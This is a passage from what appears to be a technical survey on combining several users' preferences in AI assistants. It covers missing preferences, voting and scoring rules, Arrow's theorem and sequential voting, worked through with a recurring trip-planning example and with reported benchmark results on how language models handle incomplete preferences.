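"Minimal" means that removing any one constraint from the set would end the conflict. Suppose the three friends have agreed to stay in a hotel and spend at most €600 each, and Cai asks for the town in May, when its only hotel is closed. A program can find a minimal set by removing each hard constraint in turn and putting it back only if the request becomes possible without it. The trip is still impossible without the budget limit, so the program leaves that limit out. Removing either the closure or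 the agreement about hotels would make the trip possible, so the program puts both back. Cai then knows that money is not the problem and can ask the others about camping. There may be several separate conflicts, however, so the revised request can fail for another reason.

The check considers each wish separately, so every owner's wish for a full battery by 16:00 may pass even if the transformer cannot supply all the cars at once. A scheduler later relaxes the lower-priority wishes, for example by charging some cars to only 80%, and the assistants tell the affected owners. How much each owner gets therefore depends on the priorities, but Bischof and colleagues leave open how to set them or compare them across groups. They also mention that people may misreport what they want, a risk covered in a later section.

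The researchers have not evaluated the design. They have not yet built the assistants or the part that handles preferences, so nobody knows how often the check would catch an impossible wish or how many rounds of renegotiation would follow.

### When some preferences are missing

Users rarely tell a system all their preferences. They may run out of patience or want to keep some preferences private, as Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Dealing with Incomplete Agents' Preferences and an Uncertain Agenda in Group Decision*. Often the system does not need the missing preferences. *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences* (Konczak and Lang, 2005) introduced the terms "possible winner" and "necessary winner" for this situation. A possible winner is an outcome that wins under at least one way of filling in the missing preferences, and a necessary winner is one that wins under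 all of them.

Suppose that Ana and Ben have scored all four trips and Cai has not replied. How many questions the system still has to ask depends on the aggregation rule:

- If the trip with the most first choices wins, coast in May already has two of the three votes. It is a necessary winner, and the system can book without asking Cai anything.
- If the scores are added up, coast in May has 20 points so far, coast in June 18, town in June 12 and town in May 3. Cai can add at most 10 points to each, so town in May is out and the other three are possible winners. Cai's 0 for coast in May leaves it at 20, and the 4 for coast in June brings that trip to 22. Town in June can now do no better than tie, so two questions are enough if the system settles a tie in favour of coast in June.
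- If the aim is to make the least happy traveller as happy as possible, the system also needs Cai's 6 for town in June. It never needs the score for town in May, because Ben's 1 already rules that trip out.

The first rule is the quickest, but only because Cai's opinion could not change the result.

In *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders* (2014), Xia and Conitzer note that deciding whether to stop asking is the same problem as finding a necessary winner. With four outcomes a program can try all 24 rankings that Cai might have, but with ten outcomes there are more than 3.6 million. Whether there is a faster method depends on the voting rule. Under the Borda count, which gives points for each position in a ranking, finding a necessary winner is easy. To test an outcome, the program takes one rival at a time, fills in the gaps in every voter's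 ranking as favourably as it can for that rival, and checks whether the rival overtakes the outcome. Finding the possible winners is NP-complete, even if no voter leaves more than four pairs of outcomes undecided, because an outcome has to beat all its rivals under the same completed rankings, and a change that helps against one may hurt against another. Konczak and Lang had believed that both problems were easy for all rules that give points by position, until Xia and Conitzer found a mistake in the proof. With the Borda count, a system can therefore quickly tell when to stop asking, but may not be able to quickly tell which outcomes it can drop from its questions.

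The system should also store what each user said, not only the majority results. Pini and colleagues give the example of a single user who prefers A to B and has said nothing about C. A program that keeps only the results of pairwise votes could fill in the missing results as C beating A and B beating C, which would let B win a knockout contest. But no single ranking contains all three preferences, and B cannot win.

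These ideas already have everyday uses, as Lang shows in the 2020 survey *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge*. In a poll to find a meeting date, people have to keep every proposed date free until the result is known. Suppose seven of ten colleagues have each voted for one date, with four votes for Monday, three for Tuesday and none for Wednesday or Thursday. The three remaining votes cannot bring Wednesday or Thursday level with Monday, so everyone can release those two days. Another method is to ask all voters for their first choice, then their second, and so on until there is a necessary winner, which in practice saves many questions.

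When too many preferences are missing, the two terms stop being useful. If people rank only the films they have seen, almost every film is a possible winner. A system that must decide anyway can choose the outcome with the smallest worst-case shortfall, known as the minimax regret winner. If Cai never replies and the friends add up their scores, coast in May could be at most 8 points below the best trip, while coast in June could be 12 below and town in June 18. The system would choose coast in May, even though it actually scores 2 points below coast in June. The minimax regret winner is not always a possible winner.

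Language models handle missing preferences less reliably. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, questions about people's rankings. The models did much worse on questions that had no determined answer, and in several settings they got almost none of these right. They usually filled the gap with an assumption and seldom mentioned it. When they had to compare two bundles using only a person's ranking of the individual items, they nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even over a bundle of twenty others. Such a model might decide, without asking Dina, whether the place matters more than the month.

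A system that asks about every gap is no better, since many gaps make no difference. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, give a rule for choosing the next step:

- Act if at least one outcome is acceptable under every way of filling in what is missing.
- Ask if each way has an acceptable outcome but no outcome is acceptable under all of them.
- Propose relaxing a constraint if no outcome meets the hard constraints, because more information about preferences cannot help.

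The same test works when the aggregation rule is missing. The friends' three procedures give three different trips, so an assistant has to ask which procedure they want. It would not need to ask if all three gave the same trip.

Li and colleagues tested four models on 4,320 prompts about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching two groups of people. The prompts came in pairs with the same kind of gap or constraint, but only one prompt in each pair required the model to ask a question or relax a constraint. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision on 92.6% of the prompts and got both prompts right in 85.6% of the pairs. It should simply have acted in 303 of its 321 failures, as should Claude 5 Sonnet in 468 of its 551. Hosseini and colleagues found nearly the opposite, but they tested older models with different prompts. Li and colleagues offered asking as a possible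 response, whereas the basic prompts used by Hosseini and colleagues did not indicate that a question might have no answer. When Hosseini and colleagues added "not enough information" as an option, Claude 4.5 Sonnet also began to choose it when an answer existed.

When Li and colleagues spelled out what a response had to contain, the share of fully correct responses rose from 51% to 94% for GPT-6 Astra and from 32% to 87% for Claude 5 Sonnet. Much of this gain came from putting answers in the required form. Under the original wording, GPT-6 Astra correctly chose to relax a constraint in all 720 cases that called for it, but every response failed the check because the resulting action was not in the required field. The models' decisions also improved, and improved further when the models had to supply evidence, such as an action for each way of filling the gap, which in effect made them work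 through the test. Each preference task hid only one comparison, so the models had just two possibilities to consider. If a system has already stored the preferences formally, an ordinary program can run the test and leave only the wording of the question to the model.

### Translations that are consistent but wrong

A solver reports an error if the code is broken or the constraints contradict each other, but it cannot detect when the constraints describe a different problem from the one the user meant. *SemOPT* (2026) calls the first kind of error syntactic and the second semantic. According to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), only 21–31% of failures are pure coding errors, so sending error messages back to the model does not fix most failures. In one set of tests that the survey cites, the solver found a solution for 91.1% of the problems that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote,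 but only 0.5% of them matched the intended problem.

In many of these errors, the model has lost or weakened a constraint. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) reports that, when models wrote Python code for a standard solver, at least 83.8% of the wrong answers broke a constraint of the original problem. Other errors are less visible. The task asked for the earliest of the equally good schedules, but the six-job schedule that GPT-5.5 produced with the solver leaves the first time slot empty, so every job could start one slot sooner at no extra penalty. The researchers' scoring would not catch this because it checks only the hard constraints and the total penalty.

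The check in the Siemens design detects a mistranslation only if the result violates a physical limit. If a driver asks for 40 kWh and the assistant records 40%, a 60 kWh battery gets only 24 kWh, and the check misses the error. Bischof and colleagues call faithful translation the "make-or-break assumption" of their design.

One safeguard is to translate the constraints back into plain language and ask the user to confirm them, as U-Define does. In one of its translations, the rule that the cook must get a snack during the cooking became a rule that somebody gets a snack at some point, a change that a careless reader could miss. Half of the twelve participants still complained about hard rules that the system had misread or failed to enforce. Another safeguard is to change a number in a constraint and see whether the result changes. If the friends' best trip stays the same with a budget of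 €1, the budget is probably missing from the problem. In tests that *Large Language Models as Optimizers* cites, this check raised the share of correct translations by Claude Opus from 22.6% to 31.1%.

A translation that the user would confirm can still lead to an outcome the user would reject. In one of the SoftOR problems, a manager has 29 days of work to divide among four conservation jobs. The manager's main wish is to spend at least 21 days on erosion control and wetland repair together. Lesser wishes are to use all 29 days, spend at least 10 on planting, and spend at least 10 on trails. The solver assigned 26 days to wetlands and one to each of the other jobs, and the benchmark counts this as correct. The main wish leaves at most seven days for planting, and in the formal problem seven days and one day count equally as missing the target of ten. A manager would probably prefer seven,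 but reading "at least 10 days on planting" back would not reveal that preference. For that, the manager would have to see the proposed schedule.

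## Choosing the rule that combines the preferences

The simplest way to combine several users' soft constraints is to put them all into one problem and run the solver on it, which takes no extra programming. But the solver then weighs Ana's preferences against Ben's with the same operation it uses to weigh Ana's wish for a beach against her wish for a cheap hotel. An operation that suits one person's preferences may work badly for a group.

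### Pooling everybody's constraints

With fuzzy constraints, each outcome's level in the pooled problem is the lowest level that any user gives to any part of it. Dalla Pozza and colleagues warn against pooling for this reason. Suppose 30 colleagues planning a trip all rate the town at 0.3. Twenty-nine of them rate the coast at 1, but the thirtieth rates it at 0.2. The pooled levels are 0.2 for the coast and 0.3 for the town, so the solver picks the town. One person gains 0.1 and the other 29 lose 0.7 each. If the trip also has variables for the hotel and the dates, no choice of them can raise a coast outcome above 0.2.

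A colleague who dislikes travelling and rates every trip at 0.1 does even more damage. No trip can then score above 0.1, so good and bad trips tie, and the solver may return any of them. This is the drowning effect again, but now one person's low ratings drown other people's preferences.

Weighted constraints avoid this, because other users' penalties can outweigh a finite penalty from one user. However, the total depends on how many constraints each user has written. A user with ten constraints about hotels can add far more penalty points than a user with two, even if the first doesn't care more about the trip.

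It is safer for the program to first compute each user's own score for an outcome, with whatever operation suits that user, and then combine the users' scores with a separate rule. For example, Ana can judge a trip by its weakest point even if the group adds up its members' scores.

### The rules

Write uᵢ(x) for user i's score for outcome x. Five common rules use these scores:

- The sum picks the outcome with the highest total, u₁(x) + … + uₙ(x).
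- The weighted sum first multiplies each user's scores by a weight wᵢ that is zero or more.
- Least misery picks the outcome with the highest minimum score.
- Leximin does the same but breaks ties by the second-lowest score, then the third-lowest, and so on.
- The Nash product multiplies the scores, u₁(x) × … × uₙ(x). The mathematician John Nash proposed it in 1950 for bargaining, with each score measured from what that party gets if the talks fail.

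Leximin's tie-breaking can change which trip is selected. If Cai scored coast in June at 6 instead of 4, both June trips would have a minimum of 6. Least misery could then select the town, even though Ana and Ben prefer the coast and Cai has no preference. Leximin would select the coast, because its second-lowest score is 9 and the town's is 6.

Voting rules need less from the users:

- Plurality picks the outcome with the most first choices.
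- Approval lets each user approve any number of outcomes and picks the one with the most approvals.
- The Borda count, with m outcomes, gives m − 1 points for a first place, m − 2 for a second, and so on down to 0.
- Copeland's rule holds a majority vote between every two outcomes and picks the one that wins the most of these contests.

An outcome that wins all its contests is called a Condorcet winner, and Copeland's rule always elects one if it exists. Plurality can elect an outcome that loses all its contests, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Suppose 34% of voters have the order x, y, z, another 33% have y, z, x, and 33% have z, y, x. Plurality elects x, although x would lose to either rival by 66% to 34%. The Borda count never elects an outcome that loses all its contests, according to a table of voting paradoxes that Brandt reproduces in *Arrovian Aggregation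 of Convex Preferences*, but it can fail to elect an outcome that more than half the voters rank first.

For the trip, the rules give these results, with the winners in bold:

| Rule | Coast in May | Coast in June | Town in May | Town in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | **2** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Borda | **6** | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Copeland | **3** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 20 | **22** | 13 | 18 |
| Nash product | 0 | **324** | 20 | 216 |
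| Least misery | 0 | 4 | 1 | **6** |

Leximin gives the same result as least misery because there is no tie to break. Approval is missing from the table because its result depends on the lowest score the friends would approve. If they approve every trip they score 6 or higher, town in June wins with three approvals. If they approve only trips they score 10, coast in May wins with two.

Now suppose Cai gave coast in May a 0 because an exam that month makes the trip impossible, so that option drops out. Coast in June then wins under plurality (2 first choices to 1), Borda (4 points, against 3 for town in June and 2 for town in May) and Copeland. It had already won under the sum and the Nash product, and only least misery still selects town in June. Under the voting rules, Cai's score for the winning trip rises from 0 to 4, which no honest ranking from Cai could have achieved. Cai may therefore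 be tempted to call coast in June impossible as well. All six rules in the table would then select town in June, which Cai scores at 6. The section on misreported preferences discusses this problem.

### Rankings without majority rule

Plurality, Borda and Copeland all give Cai the worst possible trip here, but a system that collects only rankings doesn't have to follow the majority. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) discusses an AI system for which this matters, the Habermas machine. Other researchers introduced it in 2024 to help a group find a statement that its members can agree on. A language model drafts 16 statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks one. After four rounds, the members themselves rank the four winning statements, and the same rule picks the final one.

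The machine uses the Schulze rule, which, like Copeland's, always elects a Condorcet winner if one exists. Chooi and colleagues object that this rule lets even a slight majority override everyone else, so the winning statement may not be common ground. The machine's developers found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements, but this was an average over their experiments and doesn't guarantee the same for any particular group.

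The proposed alternative is the proportional veto core, an idea of the economist Hervé Moulin. A group that makes up a fraction s of the users can block an outcome if all its members prefer the same set of other outcomes to it, and that set makes up more than a fraction 1 − s of the list. The core consists of all the outcomes that no group can block.

Cai is a third of the group, so Cai can block a trip only by preferring more than two thirds of the four trips to it, which means all three others. This rules out the coast in May, Cai's last choice. Ana and Ben together are two thirds of the group, so they can block a trip if they both prefer two others to it. They both prefer the two coast trips to either town trip, so they can block the town in both months, which leaves only the coast in June. Letting each friend strike out one trip in turn gives the same result in any order. The method gives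 the same compromise as the sum and the Nash product without using scores.

Its weakness is that the result depends on how the outcomes are listed. If somebody enters "coast in May" three times, once for each of three hotels, Cai can block only one of the entries. Chooi and colleagues accept this dependence and argue that the users must find the list, or the language model that generates it, broadly acceptable. In their tests, ChatGPT generated both the statements and the preferences of an imaginary population. The Schulze rule and plurality sometimes chose statements that sizeable groups would have blocked. Statements that a language model wrote to express common ground did well, but much less well when the model was poorly matched to the population.

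### The compromise that no weighting finds

A designer who thinks the sum gives Cai too little may want to give Cai's scores more weight. If Ana and Ben each keep a weight of 1 and Cai has weight w, the totals are 20 for coast in May, 18 + 4w for coast in June, 3 + 10w for town in May, and 12 + 6w for town in June. Coast in May wins if w is below 0.5, coast in June wins between 0.5 and 2.5, and town in May wins above 2.5. Town in June never wins. It comes closest at w = 2.5, where it has 27 points and coast in June and town in May each have 28.

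Giving Ana and Ben different weights doesn't help either. To see why, imagine a lottery with a 63% chance of coast in June and a 37% chance of town in May. On average it gives

- Ana 0.63 × 9 + 0.37 × 2 = 6.41,
- Ben 0.63 × 9 + 0.37 × 1 = 6.04,
- Cai 0.63 × 4 + 0.37 × 10 = 6.22.

All three averages are above the 6 that each friend gets from town in June. The lottery therefore has a higher weighted total than town in June for any weights, as long as at least one of them is above zero. But the lottery's total is an average of the totals for coast in June and town in May, so at least one of those two trips must also have a higher total than town in June. (Any chance of the coast between 62.5% and 66.7% would prove the same thing.)

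Town in June is still Pareto-efficient among the four trips. Each trip can be plotted as a point whose three coordinates are the friends' scores. Weighted sums can find only points on the outer surface of the solid that these points span, and town in June lies behind that surface. A program that offers a group "all the trade-offs" by trying thousands of weightings would never show this trip, even though it is the only one that all three friends score above 5.

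Whether the lottery is better than the town in June depends on how often the friends travel. If they go every year, two coast trips in June for every town trip in May would give average scores of 6.67 for Ana, 6.33 for Ben and 6 for Cai, so nobody would do worse than with the town every June. If they travel only once, the lottery has a 37% chance of choosing a holiday that Ben scores at 1.

A rule can also favour people with low scores by transforming the scores before adding them up. The prioritarian rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises each score to a power r between 0 and 1, so an extra point counts for more when it goes to somebody with a low score. With r = 0.5, coast in June gets 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 and town in June gets about 7.3. Coast in June wins for every r in this range. A sharper curve can change the result. For example, if the rule picks the outcome with the lowest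 sum of 1/u², where u is a person's score, town in June wins with 0.083 against 0.087 for coast in June. As the curve gets sharper still, the rule approaches leximin, which gives the lowest score priority over everything else.

### Comparing one person's scores with another's

Rules that use scores depend in different ways on how one person's scale relates to another's. Amartya Sen made this precise with a test, which a rule passes if it gives the same result for any two sets of numbers that carry the same information. The table shows what happens to the friends' trip when their scales change.

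| Change | Sum | Least misery | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Coast in June | Town in June | Coast in June |
| Add 5 to all Cai's scores | Coast in June | Coast in June | Coast in June |
| Subtract 3 from all Cai's scores | Coast in June | Town in June | Town in June |
| Triple all Cai's scores | Town in May | Coast in June | Coast in June |
| Square everybody's scores | Coast in May | Town in June | Coast in June |

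Adding up users' scores requires their scales to have the same unit, but not the same starting point, because raising all of one user's scores by a constant adds the same amount to every outcome's total. Least misery, which picks the outcome whose lowest user score is highest, requires only that score levels be comparable across users. Squaring everyone's scores therefore doesn't change its winner, provided no scores are negative.

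The Nash product requires neither a common unit nor common levels, but it does require the right zero for each person. Tripling Cai's scores triples every product and leaves their ranking unchanged. If staying at home is worth 3 to Cai and nothing to the others, the gains from coast in June are 9, 9 and 1, with a product of 81, while those from town in June are 6, 6 and 3, with a product of 108. The program has to exclude any trip that leaves somebody worse off than staying at home, because multiplying two negative gains would give a positive product. A zero also acts as a veto, since Cai's 0 for coast in May makes the product 0 even if a hundred other people score that trip at 10.

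The same issue arises with other numbers people give, such as estimates. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, point out that averaging temperatures makes sense because Celsius and Fahrenheit lead to the same average. Averaging experts' estimates of an earthquake's severity makes no sense if the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale is arbitrary. Ratings from 0 to 10 may be more like the earthquake scale, since nobody knows whether going from 9 to 10 is as large an improvement as going from 3 to 4. A median only requires that the ratings can be put in order. Extreme ratings also have little effect on it, but for the same reason it doesn't reflect how badly off a minority is. The coast in May has a median score of 10, so a rule that picks the highest median sends Cai there.

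If both levels and units are comparable, a rule that meets certain conditions must be either leximin or essentially the sum, according to a 1978 theorem by Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The rule must rank the outcomes for any set of scores, respect Pareto efficiency, treat all users alike, and compare two outcomes using only the scores for those two. People who are indifferent between all the outcomes must not affect the result, and the person who will be best off in any case must not always get their way. The Nash product is not one of the remaining rules because it also needs a meaningful zero.

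Votes can also be weighted by strength of preference, but this requires comparing strength between people, which people often hope to avoid by voting. Marc Fleurbaey and Harry Brighouse showed that when a group chooses between two outcomes, votes weighted by each person's stake select the outcome with the higher total score. Ana and Ben each gain 1 point if coast in May replaces coast in June, and Cai loses 4. The weighted vote is 4 to 2 for June, whereas a simple majority would choose May.

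### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Rankings avoid the problem of comparing scores, but majority votes on them can contradict each other. Suppose the friends are choosing among three places for next year's trip. Ana ranks them coast, town, mountains. Ben ranks them town, mountains, coast, and Cai ranks them mountains, coast, town. Ana and Cai outvote Ben to put the coast above the town, Ana and Ben put the town above the mountains, and Ben and Cai put the mountains above the coast. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so every place loses to another.

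Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the winner. If the friends first vote between the coast and the town and then put the winner against the mountains, they go to the mountains. If they begin with the town and the mountains, they end up at the coast. Plurality, Borda and Copeland all give a three-way tie.

With three voters and three outcomes, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of strict rankings (about 5.6%) produce a cycle. If all combinations are equally likely, cycles become more common as the numbers of voters and outcomes grow. Real preferences do not fit that assumption, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even small systematic departures from it can make cycles much rarer.

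Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether some other rule could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- Ordering: the result is always a ranking of the outcomes, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everybody prefers x to y, the result puts x above y.
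- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the result orders x and y depends only on how each user orders x and y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no user whose every strict preference automatically becomes the group's.

Arrow's theorem states that if there are at least three outcomes, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting between pairs fails only the second. Most familiar voting rules fail the fourth.

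The trip shows how the Borda count fails it. With the friends' real rankings, coast in May beats coast in June by 6 points to 5. Suppose Cai now moves coast in June from third place to first and leaves the rest of the ranking as it was. Coast in June gets 7 points and wins. Yet nobody has changed their mind about which of the two coast trips is better, since Cai preferred June all along. The winner changed because Cai moved coast in June past the two town trips. (Cai can also do this dishonestly, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which a later section covers, shows how general that problem is.)

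Critics question whether independence is a reasonable demand. Arrow illustrated it with a candidate who dies after the vote, arguing that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. But the political theorist Gerry Mackie notes that the condition also excludes relevant candidates. In the 2000 American presidential election, the group's preference between George W. Bush and Al Gore could not depend on what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. In the trip example, Cai's view of the town gives some indication of how much the difference between May and June matters to Cai, but independence forbids a rule from using it.

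### Incomplete rankings

Arrow's theorem assumes that both the users and the group rank all the outcomes. People who state their preferences in a CP-net often leave some outcomes incomparable, and a group that disagrees about two outcomes could declare them incomparable instead of ranking them. One might reasonably expect this extra freedom to avoid the theorem's conclusion.

If 50 people prefer A to B and 50 prefer B to A, calling the two incomparable seems right. If 99 prefer A and one prefers B, it would seem better to put A first and make it up to the dissenter on some other pair of outcomes. *Aggregating preferences cannot be fair*, by Rossi, Venable and Walsh, proves that this cannot always be done for users whose preferences have a single best and a single worst outcome. *Aggregating partially ordered preferences*, by Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2009), extends the proof to users with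 any incomplete ranking.

Their theorem applies when there are at least two users and three outcomes. The group's ranking may also leave some outcomes incomparable, but either its best outcomes must all be tied or its worst outcomes must all be tied. Every rule that satisfies unanimity and independence then has at least one weak dictator. If this user prefers A to B, the group's ranking either places A above B or leaves the two incomparable.

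The proof follows one user's influence through a series of imagined votes. In the case where the group's worst outcomes must be tied, we choose any outcome B.

1. If every user puts B either at the very top or at the very bottom, the result must also put B at the top or the bottom. Otherwise there would be an A at least as good as B and a C no better than B. Let every user now move C above A. They can do this without moving B past either of them, because B is at one end of each ranking. Unanimity puts C above A in the result. But independence keeps A at least level with B, and B at least level with C, so A must be at least level with C, which is a contradiction.
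2. Let everybody start with B at the bottom, so that B is at the bottom of the result. The users then move B to the top of their rankings one after another. Once they have all done so, B must be at the top of the result, so there is a user whose move makes B jump from bottom to top. Call this user the pivot.
3. Let the pivot rank A above B and B above C, while the others order A and C as they like. Between A and B, everybody's preferences are the same as just before the jump, so A is above B in the result. Between B and C, they are the same as just after it, so C is not above B or level with it. The result therefore cannot put C above A or level with A, since C would then also be above B. The pivot prefers A to C, and nobody can make the group say otherwise.
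4. The same argument with other outcomes in place of B covers the remaining pairs, and Pini and colleagues show that the pivot is the same user each time.

In step 3, the group may still leave A and C incomparable. If its ranking had to be complete, the group would have to rank A above C, and the pivot would be a dictator in Arrow's sense. Allowing incomparability therefore reduces the pivot's power from dictatorship to a veto.

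A veto is less worrying than a dictatorship, especially if every user has one. Under the Pareto rule, one outcome ranks above another only if all the users agree, and otherwise the two are incomparable. The rule has no dictator, but every user is a weak dictator. In the trip example, all six pairs are incomparable, so the rule doesn't help the friends choose. Because this result has four incomparable best outcomes, it falls outside the theorem's conditions, but dropping those conditions doesn't remove vetoes altogether. Pini and colleagues cite John Weymark's 1984 result that complete individual rankings and a possibly incomplete group ranking lead to rule by an oligarchy.

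A similar result holds when a system only has to choose winners, such as one trip to book, and doesn't need to rank all the other outcomes. Pini and colleagues prove that a weak dictator exists if the rule respects unanimity and is monotonic. A weak dictator here means a user who always has a favourite among the winners. Monotonicity is a strong requirement here, because a winner has to keep winning unless some user's opinion of it gets worse compared with another outcome. The Borda count fails this requirement too. When Cai moved coast in June to first place, coast in May stopped winning, although it had been at the bottom of Cai's ranking all along.

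### What each way out costs

Arrow's conditions cannot all hold, so every rule gives up at least one of them or asks users for more than a ranking.

The mildest option is to assume that people's preferences have something in common. Preferences are single-peaked if the outcomes fit on a line and each user likes an outcome less the further it is from their favourite, as with temperatures or tax rates. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with such preferences and an odd number of voters, majority voting produces no cycles and the middle voter's favourite wins. Experiments in which people vote before and after a discussion suggest that talking can make preferences more single-peaked. Majority voting also works for incomplete rankings if they remain similar enough however one fills in the gaps, or if each user orders only a few pairs. But avoiding cycles doesn't make the result fair. The friends'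 preferences are already single-peaked along a line that runs coast in May, coast in June, town in June, town in May. The middle voter is Ana or Ben, so coast in May wins. A designer also can't rely on a single line when a decision has many variables.

Relaxing the requirement of a full ranking is less promising. Allan Gibbard proved that if the group's strict preferences must still be consistent but its ties need not be, some subset of the users forms an oligarchy. The oligarchy decides whenever its members agree, and each member can veto a strict group preference that goes against their own. If every user belongs to the oligarchy, almost every disputed question ends in a tie.

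Few people would give up the Pareto condition, because without it a rule could impose a fixed ranking that ignores everyone's preferences. But it does have exceptions. If two people both want to fight a duel only because each overestimates the chance of winning, their agreement is a poor reason to hold it.

Most elections give up independence in practice. Other outcomes on the list can then affect the result, so whoever draws up the list gains influence. A poor rule can do worse damage. Rossi and colleagues describe one for CP-nets that ranks each outcome by the smallest number of worsening flips that lead to it from the user's favourite, then adds up the users' ranks. In Ana's CP-net, town in May is one flip from her favourite, coast in May, and town in June is two flips away. The rule therefore treats town in May as better than town in June, although Ana prefers June in the town, so it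 reverses her preference before combining it with anyone else's.

A group can also choose outcomes by lot. Brandt presents a result that, in this setting, turns Arrow's impossibility into an argument for one rule, maximal lotteries. In the cycle of coast, town and mountains, this rule gives each place a one-third chance. But if there is a Condorcet winner, the rule chooses it with certainty, so Cai still goes to the coast in May.

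The remaining way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to collect scores that can be compared between users. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider this kind of richer information the most promising option. The sum of the scores satisfies the equivalents of all Arrow's conditions if the scores have a common unit, and leximin does if their levels are comparable. In either case, somebody has to justify the comparison between people.

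Rescaling the scores doesn't provide that defence, and it can make the choice depend on other outcomes again. Suppose a program stretches each friend's scores so that the worst available trip gets 0 and the best gets 10. The Nash product then chooses coast in June, with 311 against 167 for town in June. If coast in May becomes impossible, coast in June becomes Cai's worst remaining trip. Cai's score for it drops from 4 to 0, which makes its product 0. Town in June now wins with 119, because a trip that had no chance of winning is no longer available. A program that rescales scores should therefore define the ends of the scale by fixed descriptions, such as "as bad as staying at home", that don't depend on which outcomes are available.

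The table shows which rules suit which situations. Proportional rules, which a later section covers, may suit groups that make many linked decisions better than any rule in the table.

| Situation | Rule | What users must supply | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A handful of outcomes and little time | Plurality | A favourite | A winner that most users would reject |
| Users can say which outcomes are acceptable | Approval | A yes or no for each outcome | The result depends on where users draw the line |
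| Broad support matters more than first places | Borda | A full ranking | Other outcomes on the list can change the winner |
| The majority should decide | Copeland | A full ranking | Ties in a cycle, and a minority may get its worst outcome |
| Rankings only, but minorities need protection | Striking out outcomes in turn | Their least favourite outcomes | Near-duplicates on the list weaken each veto |
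| A point means the same for everybody | Sum | Scores with a common unit | One user may bear most of the loss |
| Some users have larger stakes or stronger claims | Weighted sum | The same, plus agreed weights | Some compromises never win, whatever the weights |
| Nobody should be badly off | Leximin | Scores with comparable levels | Large losses for many to spare one user a small one |
| Each user has a known fallback | Nash product | Scores measured from the fallback | A score of zero works as a veto |

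## Voting on one feature at a time

Copeland's rule requires about 30 million head-to-head votes for the five-variable trip, which has 7,776 outcomes. Sequential voting, in which the group settles the variables one after another, requires only five votes with six options each. *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains* (Lang and Xia, 2009) develops this method for users with CP-nets, and *Multi-Agent Soft Constraint Aggregation* (Dalla Pozza, Rossi and Venable) adapts it to soft constraints.

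### The procedure

The group first needs an order for the variables and a local rule for each one, meaning the voting rule that applies to that variable alone. It then repeats three steps for each variable:

1. Each user works out the best level still reachable with each value of the variable, given the values already chosen.
2. The users rank the values by these levels, and the local rule picks one.
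3. The program fixes that value in every user's constraint problem and passes the consequences on to the other variables.

If the group has already chosen d₁, …, dₖ₋₁, user i's level for value v of the next variable is

Lᵢ(v) = max { uᵢ(x) : x₁ = d₁, …, xₖ₋₁ = dₖ₋₁, xₖ = v },

where x runs through all complete outcomes. Finding this maximum means solving the user's whole problem, which is NP-hard in general. If the user's constraints form a tree, directional arc consistency finds it quickly. With m such users, n variables and d values per variable, the total work grows in proportion to m × n² × d², as Cornelio shows in *Preference reasoning and aggregation over combinatorial domains in uncertain and multi-agent scenarios*, a doctoral thesis. The number of outcomes, dⁿ, does not appear in this formula.

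Suppose the three friends vote on the place first, by majority. Ana's best trip to the coast scores 10 and her best trip to the town scores 6. Ben's scores are the same, while Cai's are 4 for the coast and 10 for the town. The coast wins by two votes to one. Next, they vote on the month for the coast trip. Ana and Ben prefer May (10 against 9) and Cai prefers June (4 against 0), so the friends go to the coast in May.

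### Votes that assume the best

Cai gave the coast a 4 assuming that the group would then choose June. Each user sets every level optimistically in this way, imagining that the remaining votes will go as that user wishes.

The effect is stronger if the friends vote on the month first. All three vote for May, but Ana and Ben do so because they want to go to the coast then, while Cai wants to go to the town. Cai then loses the vote on the place and ends up at the coast in May.

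Replacing the majority vote with a rule that uses the levels themselves doesn't remove the problem:

| Rule for each variable | Place first | Month first |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Coast in May | Coast in May |
| Sum | Coast in June | Coast in May |
| Least misery | Town in June | Town in May |

If the friends vote on the place first, each rule picks the same trip as it does when they apply it to whole trips. If they vote on the month first, least misery picks a poor trip, even though it is meant to protect the least happy traveller. May has a level of 10 for all three friends, while June has levels of 9, 9 and 6, so the rule picks May. In May, the lowest score is 0 at the coast and 1 in the town, so the rule picks the town, and Ben gets a 1. The town in June would have given everybody a 6.

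### A requirement that only one user has

Now suppose Cai has an exam in the town in May and can't be at the coast that month. If the users' constraints were pooled into one problem, Cai's level of 0 for the coast in May would rule that trip out for everyone. In sequential voting, it only puts the trip at the bottom of Cai's ranking, where it already was, so the votes don't change and the group books a trip that Cai can't attend.

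If the friends still have to choose a hotel and a means of transport, Cai's preferences no longer affect those choices either. Under fuzzy constraints, a 0 for the place and month gives every remaining outcome a level of 0, so all the hotels tie. The procedure breaks ties by a fixed order, such as alphabetical order, so Cai's vote may go to whichever hotel comes first.

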